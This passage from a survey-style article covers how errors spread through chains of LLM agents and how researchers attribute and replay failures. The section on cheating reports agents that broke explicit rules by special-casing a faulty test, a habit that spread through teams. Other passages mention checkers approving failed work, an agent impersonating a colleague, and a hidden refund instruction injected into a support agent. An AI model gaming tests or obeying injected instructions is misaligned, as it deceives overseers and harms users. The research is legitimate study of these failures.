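All three gained 32 to 43 points on planted errors. On natural failures, two gained 3 points or less and the third gained 18. None reached the 55.6% that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored on Who&When without such training.

With more training, scores on the planted test kept rising, but those on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. *Aegis* attributes this to the model learning the style of the synthetic data. The researchers stopped at two passes partly because of the Who&When results, so the scores in the last column are slightly inflated. Compared with training the model to copy the labels, reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, gave Qwen2.5-14B a smaller gain on planted errors (14 points) but a larger one on Who&When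 (about 5 points).

One response is to model the planted errors on natural ones. *CORRECT* (2025) pairs each successful run with the most similar human-labelled failure and has GPT-5 plant a comparable error. Its dataset has 2,226 runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Realistic errors may still not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted errors covered nearly all the errors the models made on their own, but training on them did not teach the models to correct themselves. That study concerned a single model's reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about tracing failures between agents.

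Training on TracerTraj produced the more encouraging result, raising the share of labelled steps that Qwen3-8B found in Who&When's long logs from at most 3.5% to 20.7%. But TracerTraj mixes planted errors with corrected natural failures, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not train a model on each part separately, so the natural failures may have contributed as much to the improvement as the planted errors.

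## How errors spread between agents and hide their origin

Researchers who plant an error know where it starts, so they can follow it through the later steps. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) does this with a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. In its illustrative example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent then calculates a growth rate from the wrong figure, a writer agent attributes the growth to supply-chain disruption, and a reviewer agent approves the report.

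### One wrong figure in five steps

In a hypothetical case with simpler numbers and a fifth agent, a company's costs rose 5%, from $60 million last year to $63 million this year. A user asks whether the company should go ahead with an expansion.

| Step | Agent | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research agent | The company's accounts | Costs were $60 million last year and $72 million this year |
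| 2 | Analyst | The two figures | Costs rose by 20% |
| 3 | Writer | The growth rate | Costs rose sharply because of supply problems |
| 4 | Reviewer | The draft report | The report is clear and consistent |
| 5 | Adviser | The approved report | Postpone the expansion |

Only the research agent sees the accounts, so no later agent can check the figure against them. The analyst's arithmetic is correct. The figure no longer appears by step 3, so a developer who searches the final report for "$72 million" will find nothing.

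The writer also makes its own error by inventing the supply problems. A developer working backwards from the bad advice finds this error first and may blame the writer. But deleting the invented problems would not remove the statement that costs rose sharply, and the adviser would probably still recommend postponing.

### Agents accept what they receive

An agent can rely on a false claim without repeating it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion would not hold without it. The adviser meets the second condition, although it never mentions a cost figure.

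Xie and colleagues also model how a claim spreads over several rounds of messages. Suppose each agent that holds the claim has a chance *β* of persuading a given receiver in one round. If *k* such agents write to the same receiver, the chance that it adopts the claim is

1 − (1 − *β*)ᵏ

For a decentralised network, the best fit was *β* = 0.37, which means that one sender would persuade the receiver 37% of the time and three would do so 75% of the time. Agents rarely dropped a claim once they had adopted it, with a fitted rate of at most 2.5% per round across the networks tested.

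The formula treats each sender as a separate attempt at persuasion, but three agents may all be repeating one source. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how repeated claims gain credibility because agents take agreement as evidence of correctness. A developer reading a trace can make the same mistake. If three agents all got a cost figure from the research agent, their agreement is no better evidence than one agent's report.

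### What summaries and plans leave out

A summary can mention a requirement without conveying that it is binding. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), one agent's handoff note still mentions a required approval but calls it a formality that should not block the deadline. The note would pass a simple check for whether it mentions the approval, but the next agent has no reason to wait for it.

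The software around the agents also discards information. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) identifies five points where this happens in a system that splits an investigation among several workers. The software shortens tool results, limits how many turns a worker gets, drops old messages, passes only some findings to the agent that writes the verdict, and may keep nothing for the next run. If it cuts the one line that contradicts an error, every later agent can reach a wrong conclusion even if it reasons sensibly.

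A planner's omission is harder to notice because it leaves no false sentence to find. In the AgentFail travel example, the agents after the planner could follow its instructions exactly and still produce a plan that was too long. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) attributes the vast majority of unrecoverable failures in its pipelines to a flawed plan in the first step. The risk varied with the task, with GPT-4o making planning errors in 11.02% of cases on one benchmark and 40.49% on AgiEval, a set of exam questions.

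### Loops, checkers and merged branches

When an agent gets stuck in a loop, dozens of similar steps can hide the original mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A developer who read only those turns might think the failure was caused by a colleague who was slow to reply.

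Loops can also make an error appear as a different kind of failure. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test suite with 12 multi-agent systems, describes runs in which one agent found the right answer but the replanning agent kept rejecting it until the run timed out. The visible failure was the timeout, which was caused by the replanning agent's misjudgement.

A checking agent can let errors spread by approving work without looking at the evidence. *TeamBench* (2026), which gives planning, execution and checking to separate agents, reports that checkers wrongly approved 49.4% of the failed work on which they gave a verdict. The rate falls to 22.3% if missing verdicts count as failures to approve, which implies that checkers gave no verdict on more than half of the failed work. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that they caught more errors. A checker's approval is weak evidence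 that the earlier steps were sound.

When branches run in parallel, the node that merges them may receive conflicting results. Suppose one branch correctly reports costs of $63 million, another wrongly reports $72 million, and the merging node averages them to get $67.5 million. That number appears in neither branch, so searching for it leads only to the merging node. Averaging the figures was a mistake, but the original error came from the second branch.

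### Controlled experiments on chains of agents

Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's answers to 140 questions about company filings, changing amounts of money by 15–40%. They then looked for the errors in each agent's output using GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, and a program that compared numbers with known correct values.

| Output checked | GPT-4o | Number-matching program |
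|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop for both detectors is at the first handoff, where the analyst turns raw figures into growth rates and ratios. This fits the five-step example, but part of the drop may come from errors that disappeared from the text, since these also count as undetected. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with another model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the final report.

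Checking the numbers after every handoff and passing on corrections reduced error survival to 16.2%, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, their end check could only flag errors, because no agent remained to correct them, so the comparison doesn't show how well a final check followed by a repair would work.

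Singh and Pawar also claim that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of the written narrative. They base this on the last of their three checks, which caught 10.7% of errors. That figure appears to be a share of all 346 errors, of which only 24.6% were still in the writer's text after the earlier checks. If so, the last check caught about 43% of the errors it could have caught.

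In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted one error early in chains of three to seven arithmetic stages run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. As the chains got longer, the average number of corrupted later stages rose from 0.93 to 4.67. That is close to the maximum, and the researchers acknowledge that the growth is partly built into the test. If each calculation uses the previous result, one wrong number usually makes all the later ones wrong.

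Each type of fault was tested in 30 runs. When a tool call failed, the final answer was correct in every run, because the model did the calculation itself. When an instruction was ambiguous, the answer was correct in 30% of runs. It was never correct with polluted context, conflicting outputs or an action taken too soon. Retrying did not help with these three faults, because each new attempt started from the same bad information. An agent can see that a tool has failed, but it may not notice that a number in its input is false.

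Later agents in a chain sometimes correct or omit an earlier mistake. In Singh and Pawar's unchecked chain, nearly four in ten planted errors did not reach the final report. An early error is therefore not necessarily the cause of a later failure.

### How far the cause is from the symptom

On Dify and Coze, most failures appear in the node where they begin. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* found that cause and symptom were in different nodes in 32% of AgentFail's cases. In more than 10%, the two were over 40% of the workflow apart, or more than eight nodes in a 20-node workflow.

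Faults in logic and control nodes were the most likely to show up in another node, at 45%, compared with about 40% for LLM and agent nodes. This is expected because a faulty condition can send work down the wrong path without producing any bad text itself, so the first strange output comes from a later node.

The gaps look much longer in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, in which Claude annotated 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run. But the study usually places the symptom at the final output, even if signs of trouble appeared earlier, which lengthens the gaps and means the figures are not directly comparable with AgentFail's.

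In 72% of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In about 60 runs, then, a developer could find a contradiction that the agents had ignored. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the false information. This last result is less surprising because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which the response worked would probably have succeeded.

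TraceElephant provides some evidence that early errors are harder to trace. On its Magentic-One runs, the step-level accuracy of automated attribution depended strongly on when the error occurred:

| Position of the labelled step | Correct step named |
|---|---|
| Early | 8% |
| Middle | 19% |
| Late | 52% |

In Magentic-One, late errors were located more accurately than early ones. Chen and colleagues, who built TraceElephant, suggest that early planning mistakes stay hidden while the system explores and replans, whereas late mistakes leave clear contradictions nearby. However, accuracy hardly varied with the error's position in CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent, so an early position does not by itself make an error hard to find. A model that tended to pick late steps would also produce the Magentic-One result, even if it were no better at recognizing late errors than early ones.

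### Distance, missing inputs and joint causes

Three difficulties can make a cause hard to find, and each needs a different remedy. One is the number of steps between the error and the failure. In the cost example, the bad advice comes four steps after the wrong figure. If the log is complete, a developer can trace the advice back to the 20% rise, then to the $72 million, and check that figure against the accounts. A hundred irrelevant steps along the way would slow the search, but the answer would still be in the log. A tool that follows data from step to step could help.

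If the log contains only outputs, the developer can still find the $72 million but would need a fuller log to tell whether the research agent misread the accounts or received the wrong page. However, missing inputs cannot explain the 8% score for early errors on Magentic-One if Chen and colleagues used their default setting, which includes the full record.

Joint causes can defeat a diagnosis even when the log is short and complete, because the developer may have to test two corrections together.

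### Failures without an error signal

An error is even harder to trace when nothing marks the run as failed. In *MAESTRO*, about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible answer that was wrong or lacked necessary detail.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or insufficient detail | 47.61% | Yes |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% | Yes |
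| Empty answer | 15.96% | No |
| Software exception | 6.38% | No |
| Time-out | 1.86% | No |
| Other | 0.54% | No |

A silent failure is harder to trace than an explicit error, which gives the developer a place to start. The next agent has no reason to treat the faulty answer differently from a correct one, and the developer may learn of the problem only when a user complains.

The 75% figure for silent failures depends on which language model classified them, because the judge models sometimes gave the same failure different labels. When one system replied that it could not answer because its tools did not cover the question, GPT-OSS-120B classified the reply as an empty answer and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as a wrong fact. *MAESTRO* counts wrong facts as silent failures and empty answers as explicit ones. If a judge classified all the empty answers as wrong facts, the silent share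 would rise to about 91%.

Judges that saw only the text of a run also missed failures of the system itself. For example, agents might repeat the correct answer in a review loop until the run times out, without ever submitting it. A judge without access to the run's status could mark that run as successful.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can pick up behaviours as well as false statements from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test alone.

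When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Other Luna agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Among these, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the reviewed code cheated too. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test.

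Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see code from six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, the share of cheaters was 30% where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

In the cost example, a factual error spreads without the analyst making a new mistake, so correcting the research agent's figure would also correct the growth rate. But an agent that picks up a habit of cheating from a teammate breaks a rule in its own instructions. In Vaid's first experiment, every cheater wrote its own code instead of pasting a teammate's, so correcting the first cheat would not change the others' code.

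The habit of cheating can also carry over to a task that shares no data with the first. In one experiment, agents started a new problem with an empty team record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

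The instructions themselves caused some of the cheating. Before seeing any teammate's work, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions left that sentence out. A method that looked for the first cheater would attribute the failure to whichever agent acted first rather than to the instructions, and the next run could fail in the same way.

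### A method that models how errors spread

Liao, Zhai and colleagues built a method called EMFA that reconstructs an error's path before naming a cause. Their October 2026 paper, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), describes five stages:

1. EMFA finds the step at which the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer, and uses the query to list what a correct answer needs.
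2. It divides the log into subtasks and links each step to the earlier steps whose information it uses.
3. It follows these links backwards from the failure. It then goes forwards along the same links and marks where an error enters, changes, continues or disappears. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents pursue the same goal without making progress.
4. It selects up to two suspects from the error paths and up to two from the loops.
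5. A language model judges which suspect's correction would have saved the run.

In the cost example, the forward pass should identify the research agent as the source of the wrong figure and the analyst as an agent that passed it on. The writer's invented explanation might still be flagged as a possible cause, so the last stage would have to determine that removing it would not change the advice.

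Liao and colleagues tested EMFA with GPT-4o on Who&When, without reference answers. EMFA found 32.76% of the labelled steps on the long logs and 50.00% on the short ones. The previous best results, from the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, were 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points lower. On the long logs, that difference is two runs out of 58, which could easily be chance.

The gain also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, EMFA found 24.56% to 29.31% of the steps on the long logs and about 40% on the short ones, which did not beat the earlier method's published scores. In a test on about half of the long logs, Opus 4.8 found 39.3% with an ordinary prompt. A stronger model may therefore help more than a detailed account of the error's path, but Liao and colleagues did not test EMFA with a model that strong.

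They also removed each source of suspects in turn:

| Version of EMFA | Step, long logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.76% | 50.00% |
| Without error paths | 1.72% | 13.49% |
| Without loops | 31.03% | 33.33% |

Following error paths matters more than looking for loops. The loop search helped mainly on the short logs and added only one correct step on the long ones. But both reduced versions could name at most two suspects instead of four, so some of the loss may come from fewer chances to include the right step.

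EMFA was less accurate at naming the agent on some of the longer logs. Liao and colleagues suggest this may be because errors spread in ways that its paths and loops don't capture. Its extra analysis also takes more computation than a simple prompt. Like other methods that use Who&When's logs, EMFA can't recover inputs that the logs omit. It also returns only one agent and step, so it can't report a joint repair across several steps.

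The last stage is also only a prediction, because EMFA never runs the system with the correction in place. The model might predict that the adviser would approve the expansion once the cost figure is right, when the real adviser would have postponed it for another reason.

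## Replaying a failed run with a step changed

EMFA ends with a prediction about whether a correction would have made the run succeed. Replay tests such a prediction by running the system with the correction. In the travel planner example, a developer would restore the workflow to just before the planning agent split the task, replace the split with one that includes the time limit, and let the later agents continue. If the new plan meets the limit, the bad split may have been the cause. One success is weak evidence, though, because the later agents might have met the limit on a second try even with the original split.

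### The original action as a control

Suppose the developer replays the run ten times with the corrected split and seven runs succeed. The developer then replays it ten times with the original split, and three succeed. The effect of the correction is

0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

The correction gets no credit for the other 0.3, because the workflow recovers that often without it.

With only ten replays of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the correction might do almost nothing. With 50 replays of each kind and the same success rates, the interval would be about 0.22 to 0.58.

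Results vary a great deal when a run is repeated without changes. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. They also gave each of their 536 failed runs up to three fresh attempts, and 6.90% succeeded at least once. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer, or adding a critic, did no better (4.29% and 3.73%).

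One of those successes was a "repair" only in the sense that the final answer was correct. The task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the agents never found the weather records. A fresh attempt still lacked the records but correctly answered 30%, while acknowledging that the figure came from general historical patterns.

### Rebuilding the steps before the change

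A full rerun changes the early steps as well as the suspected one. Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to keep the early steps fixed. It records every request to a model or tool, along with the reply. During replay, it restarts the system and returns the recorded reply to each request that matches the record. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. From the chosen step onwards, the models and tools run live.

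The original failure recurred in 80.78% of these replays, compared with 67.97% of full reruns. The gain was about 10 percentage points when two or three nodes came before the chosen step and about 26 points when at least nine did. In 71% of the cases, two or three nodes came before it.

Luan and colleagues then used SymTrace to test repairs. A set of rules and a model judge picked a suspicious step, and the system got one chance to continue from there with advice that matched the symptom. This repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for one chance at a random step and 1.31% for one at the last step. An extra chance alone therefore can't explain the result, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of step and how much from the quality of the advice.

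### DoVer turns a suspicion into a test

*DoVer*, released in December 2025, restores a saved copy of the system's state, called a checkpoint, instead of feeding back recorded replies. DoVer splits the log into separate attempts at the task, one for each new plan, and a language model names a suspected step in each. The model then edits the plan or the instruction that the coordinating agent sends to another agent, and the system continues from there. DoVer does this three times for each edit and sorts the results:

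- Validated: at least two of the three runs succeed.
- Partly validated: fewer than two succeed, but in at least two runs the agents carry out the edit and get noticeably closer to the answer.
- Refuted: the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress.
- Inconclusive: anything else, often because the agents did not follow the edit.

*DoVer* reports these results with GPT-4o:

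| Tasks | Attempts tested | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

With a different agent framework, 49.0% of the runs on a set of maths problems succeeded. These rates count attempts within a run, so they are not the share of failed tasks that DoVer repaired. The paper concludes that DoVer verifies or falsifies most hypotheses, but 123 of the 234 tests in the table (53%) were inconclusive.

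The main results also lack a replay of the unedited message. If an attempt had a 30% chance of succeeding without any edit, a useless edit would still count as validated 22% of the time. The chance may be lower than 30% on these tasks. Two self-correction methods, applied at the end of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, rescued none of them. But those methods started after the agents had already gone wrong, so their results can't replace a replay of the original message at the same step.

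In one refuted case, the model's hypothesis was that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again. The refutation is convincing here. But if a run contained two mistakes that both needed repair, it would still fail after a good correction to one of them, and DoVer could label a real cause as refuted.

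Inconclusive tests can still help a developer. Several failed because the browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDFs. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

### Dividing credit between two steps

Causal Agent Replay, the redrawing method that Shah published in June 2026, compares the distribution of outcomes after a redrawn step with the original failure, and it needs no written correction. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model.

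Shah's main example is a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund and then calls the refund tool. Causal Agent Replay identifies the decision rather than the tool call, which does the damage but only carries out that decision.

If a failure depends on two steps, Shapley values divide the credit for it between them. For example, a run might fail only if both steps go wrong, as they did in the original run, and each step might go wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again.

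| Original steps kept | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Step 1 | 0.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Now add the original mistakes one at a time. Adding step 1 first raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.21. Adding step 2 then raises it to 1.00, a contribution of 0.70. In the opposite order, the two contributions swap. Each step's Shapley value is the average over both orders:

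(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

The two values add up to 0.91, the full rise from 0.09 to 1.00. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for a test case of this kind, and about zero for a third, irrelevant step.

Measuring each step separately counts some of the effect twice. Choosing again at step 2 lowers the chance of failure by 0.70. Choosing again at step 1 lowers it by 0.91, because step 2 then runs again too. These reductions add up to 1.61, although the total to explain is only 0.91.

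Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown. A developer also can't tell from equal Shapley shares how many steps to repair. If the run failed whenever *either* step went wrong, each step would get 0.245, again half of the total, and the developer would have to repair both. In the earlier example, where the run fails only if both steps go wrong, repairing one is enough.

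### Failures that need two repairs

The minimal repair sets that Li and colleagues introduced in August 2026 preserve this difference. In their simulated workflows, one agent sends work to two others, and a fourth combines the results. One message needed repair in 30 workflows, either of two repairs was enough in another 30, and two messages both needed repair in a further 30.

Changing one message at a time found every repair in the first 60 workflows but none of the 30 joint repairs. Li and colleagues' method, which also tests selected pairs, found the complete set of repairs in all 90. It used 25.3 replays on average, compared with 56.3 for testing every message individually and every pair, and 3,285 for computing exact Shapley values.

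The researchers repeated the test on 24 arithmetic tasks, with a small Qwen model as the agents. They changed the numbers that one or both of the middle agents sent to the last agent, then restored the correct numbers during replay. Li and colleagues' method found all eight repairs that required restoring both messages. Changing one message at a time found none of them, and neither did a language model that only read the log.

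The method depends on an accurate map of which messages feed into which steps. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the connections, the share of workflows with a complete answer fell from 100% to 55.2%. Dify and similar platforms store the connections between nodes, which should help, but two nodes may also influence each other through a shared database that the workflow diagram doesn't show. Li and colleagues also supplied the correct messages, so their experiments tested whether the method could find the faulty messages, but not whether it could write a repair.

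### ReplayRCA measures whether a diagnosis works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) is a benchmark that scores models by replay. A model reads a failed run from the simulated back office of an online shop, where a worker agent handles refunds, recalls and stock. The model picks a step and writes one replacement action. The program restores the shop to its state before that step, performs the replacement and lets the worker continue. It does this five times, then another five times with the worker's original action as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points.

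Canale and Soulis used 62 failures that tended to recur. They included a failure only if the worker failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action.

In one 44-step run, the worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an email that failed the final check. Thirteen models diagnosed it:

| Replacement action | Models | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Effect |
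|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a corrected email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send another version of the email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up one of the orders | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The larger refund did harm, which its five failures alone could not show. The table also shows why the placebo has to start at the same step as the correction. Replaying the original refund at step 42 let the worker write the email again, and three runs succeeded. Replaying the faulty email at step 43 gave the worker no chance to rewrite it.

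Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest score, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku scored 15.2 points higher at that setting, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model diagnoses best. There were five failures that no model repaired.

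Subtracting the placebo noticeably changed some comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's replacements led to success in 53.2% of continuations and Claude Opus 5.5's in 45.5%, but after the subtraction their scores were 42.3 and 42.9. DeepSeek's score fell further because it had more often picked steps from which the worker would have recovered anyway.

Models that agreed with the others on which step to choose did not necessarily repair more runs. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most often picked by the other models in 87% of cases, more than any other model, but came eighth on repair. Choosing a step by its position did not help either. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1, although on *Who&When Pro* a rule that always picked one of the last two steps was right about half the time.

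Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs as they happened. A supervisor could replace one action before an irreversible step, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the finished run and 30.6 when it supervised. It often intervened early by making the worker read a document or an order. The worker could still repeat its mistake afterward. The three other models tested in both roles showed no reliable difference between their scores in the two roles.

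A model can score well without finding the root cause. If a worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment can fix the run. Canale and Soulis accept either answer because an operator mainly wants a correction that works, but they acknowledge that researchers studying why agents fail also need labels for the cause.

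### Who writes the correct action?

A bad correction can make a real cause look harmless, and a very good one can complete the rest of the task for the agents. Replay improved AgentFail's search for faulty nodes, but an oracle supplied the corrected outputs. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write up to three replacements for each step and treats the step as a cause if any of them turns the failure into a success. Without a control, this rule can mistake luck for a cause. If a useless replacement had a 10% chance of succeeding, three tries would implicate a harmless step 27% of the time.

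CausalFlow's prompt also contains the reference answer. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed it, results fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web questions, and by 6 points on a medical browsing benchmark, but did not fall on maths or coding tasks. They say that they instruct the model in the prompt not to use the answer directly, and that web tasks lack an automatic test to narrow down the possible repairs. The lack of a test may explain why the answer helps, but neither point shows that the model kept the answer out of its corrections.

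On the web tasks, CausalFlow also had a model predict the outcome instead of rerunning the later steps. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each web benchmark and estimated the precision of these predictions at 90.9% and 86.2%.

ReplayRCA gives the diagnosing model neither the answer nor the reason for the failure. It also removes or shortens free text in the replacement action so that the model can't pass instructions to the worker. But in the compensation case, the most successful replacement was the finished email, which a capable model could write for a weaker worker. Making a similar change at an unrelated step is a useful control. If the run succeeds just as often, the result doesn't single out the suspected step as the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that an earlier method, REFLECT,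 used both wrong-step and placebo controls.

Shah's approach doesn't need anyone to write the correction, but it can miss a defect that causes the same error on every rerun. The travel planner's prompt lacked the time limit, so the agent would probably leave it out each time. Rerunning the step would then show no effect, even though the defect was in that node.

### The cost of testing every step

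The number of runs needed for replay grows quickly. Testing 50 steps with three corrections each and ten repeats takes 1,500 continuations, and ten placebo runs per step add another 500. Most methods therefore test only a few suspected failure points. DoVer tested three or four attempts per failed run on the Who&When tasks, with three runs each. TraceElephant's re-execution, which raised step accuracy by three points, tried at most three steps.

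*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) proposes predicting which events are worth replaying. Its program uses 13 features, such as an event's place in the flow of messages, and needs no replays once trained. On types of trace not used in training, it found 93% of the five most influential events, compared with 73% for a simpler formula and about 45% for random choice. The training labels came from replays that removed an event, so the program predicts how much an event mattered, not whether correcting it would save the run.

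### Tools that cannot safely run twice

Restoring a checkpoint does not unsend an email or cancel a payment. A service may reject an exact duplicate of an earlier request, but an agent rarely repeats a request exactly. In the experiments in *ACRFence* (2026), agents made different tool calls after a restore, and these got past duplicate checks. ACRFence has a small language model compare each irreversible call with earlier ones before the call goes through.

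Another solution is to reuse recorded replies for some calls and run the others live. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer choose which. In a test with six recorded failures and simulated model calls, the replays failed with the faulty code and passed once the code had a safeguard.

Recorded replies work well before the changed step, where the agents should make the same requests as in the original run. After that step, a successful correction will often lead them to make new requests, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit rule for requests that have no recorded reply. For an n8n workflow that sends emails and updates customer records, the safest choice is a test mailbox and a copy of the database.

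Even a tool that only reads information may behave differently during replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered normally in the original run but refused the request during replay. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, rebuilt earlier states by repeating the agent's actions. Small differences in timing sometimes made the replay diverge from the original run. The researchers retried up to three times and excluded the cases they still could not replay, so the results cover only replayable failures.

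The effect of such exclusions depends on the task. Naagarajan and Streif checked whether the known correct actions could still make a run succeed after its early steps. The share of recoverable failures ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for telecom support. They left out airline tasks because replaying complete runs did not reproduce the benchmark's scores.

### Hidden state

A restored system can look identical to the original and still behave differently. In their November 2026 study of AppWorld, Liu and Lu compared two ways of rebuilding 71 failed runs. The method that controlled randomness more strictly reproduced 68 runs, while the other reproduced 42. When they ignored the printed text and compared only the database changes and test results, the stricter method matched 70 runs and the other matched 66.

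But two rebuilt states could pass these checks without being equivalent. In one case, printed output, database changes and test results all matched. Liu and Lu then sent the same password-reset request to both copies. The copies returned the same reply but stored different data, because they were at different points in their sequence of random numbers.

In a second test on the same case, repeated logins in one copy had produced the same access token, so logging out cancelled a token that a later request needed, and the app refused to add a playlist. In the other copy, the tokens differed and the request worked. In practice, a developer who tested a correction at that point could wrongly reject it because the token had been cancelled.

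Liu and Lu note that they ran fixed code instead of live agents and did not measure whether hidden differences change the results of repairs or the ranking of debugging methods. They also note that a stricter tool such as SymTrace, which compares the content of every request, might have rejected the mismatched copies.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five restored runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random sequence, and saving it too removed every difference. The final grade was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used no language model,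 so the effect on real agents is unknown.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often a restored run matches the live one, and they find no such figure for DoVer, CausalFlow or Causal Agent Replay. Shah reports how often the replayed actions match, because hosted models are not fully repeatable even with their randomness set to zero. Canale and Soulis use a deterministic simulator and, before changing anything, confirm that every recorded observation reappears exactly. This check is strong, but few real workflows could pass it.

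A placebo, which replays the original action, protects against part of the problem. If the corrected and original actions both start from the same restored copy, any hidden difference between that copy and the failed run affects both, so the comparison is fair. However, it measures only the correction's effect in the restored run, and a developer still has to show that this run behaves like the one that failed.

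## Automated methods that name the agent and step

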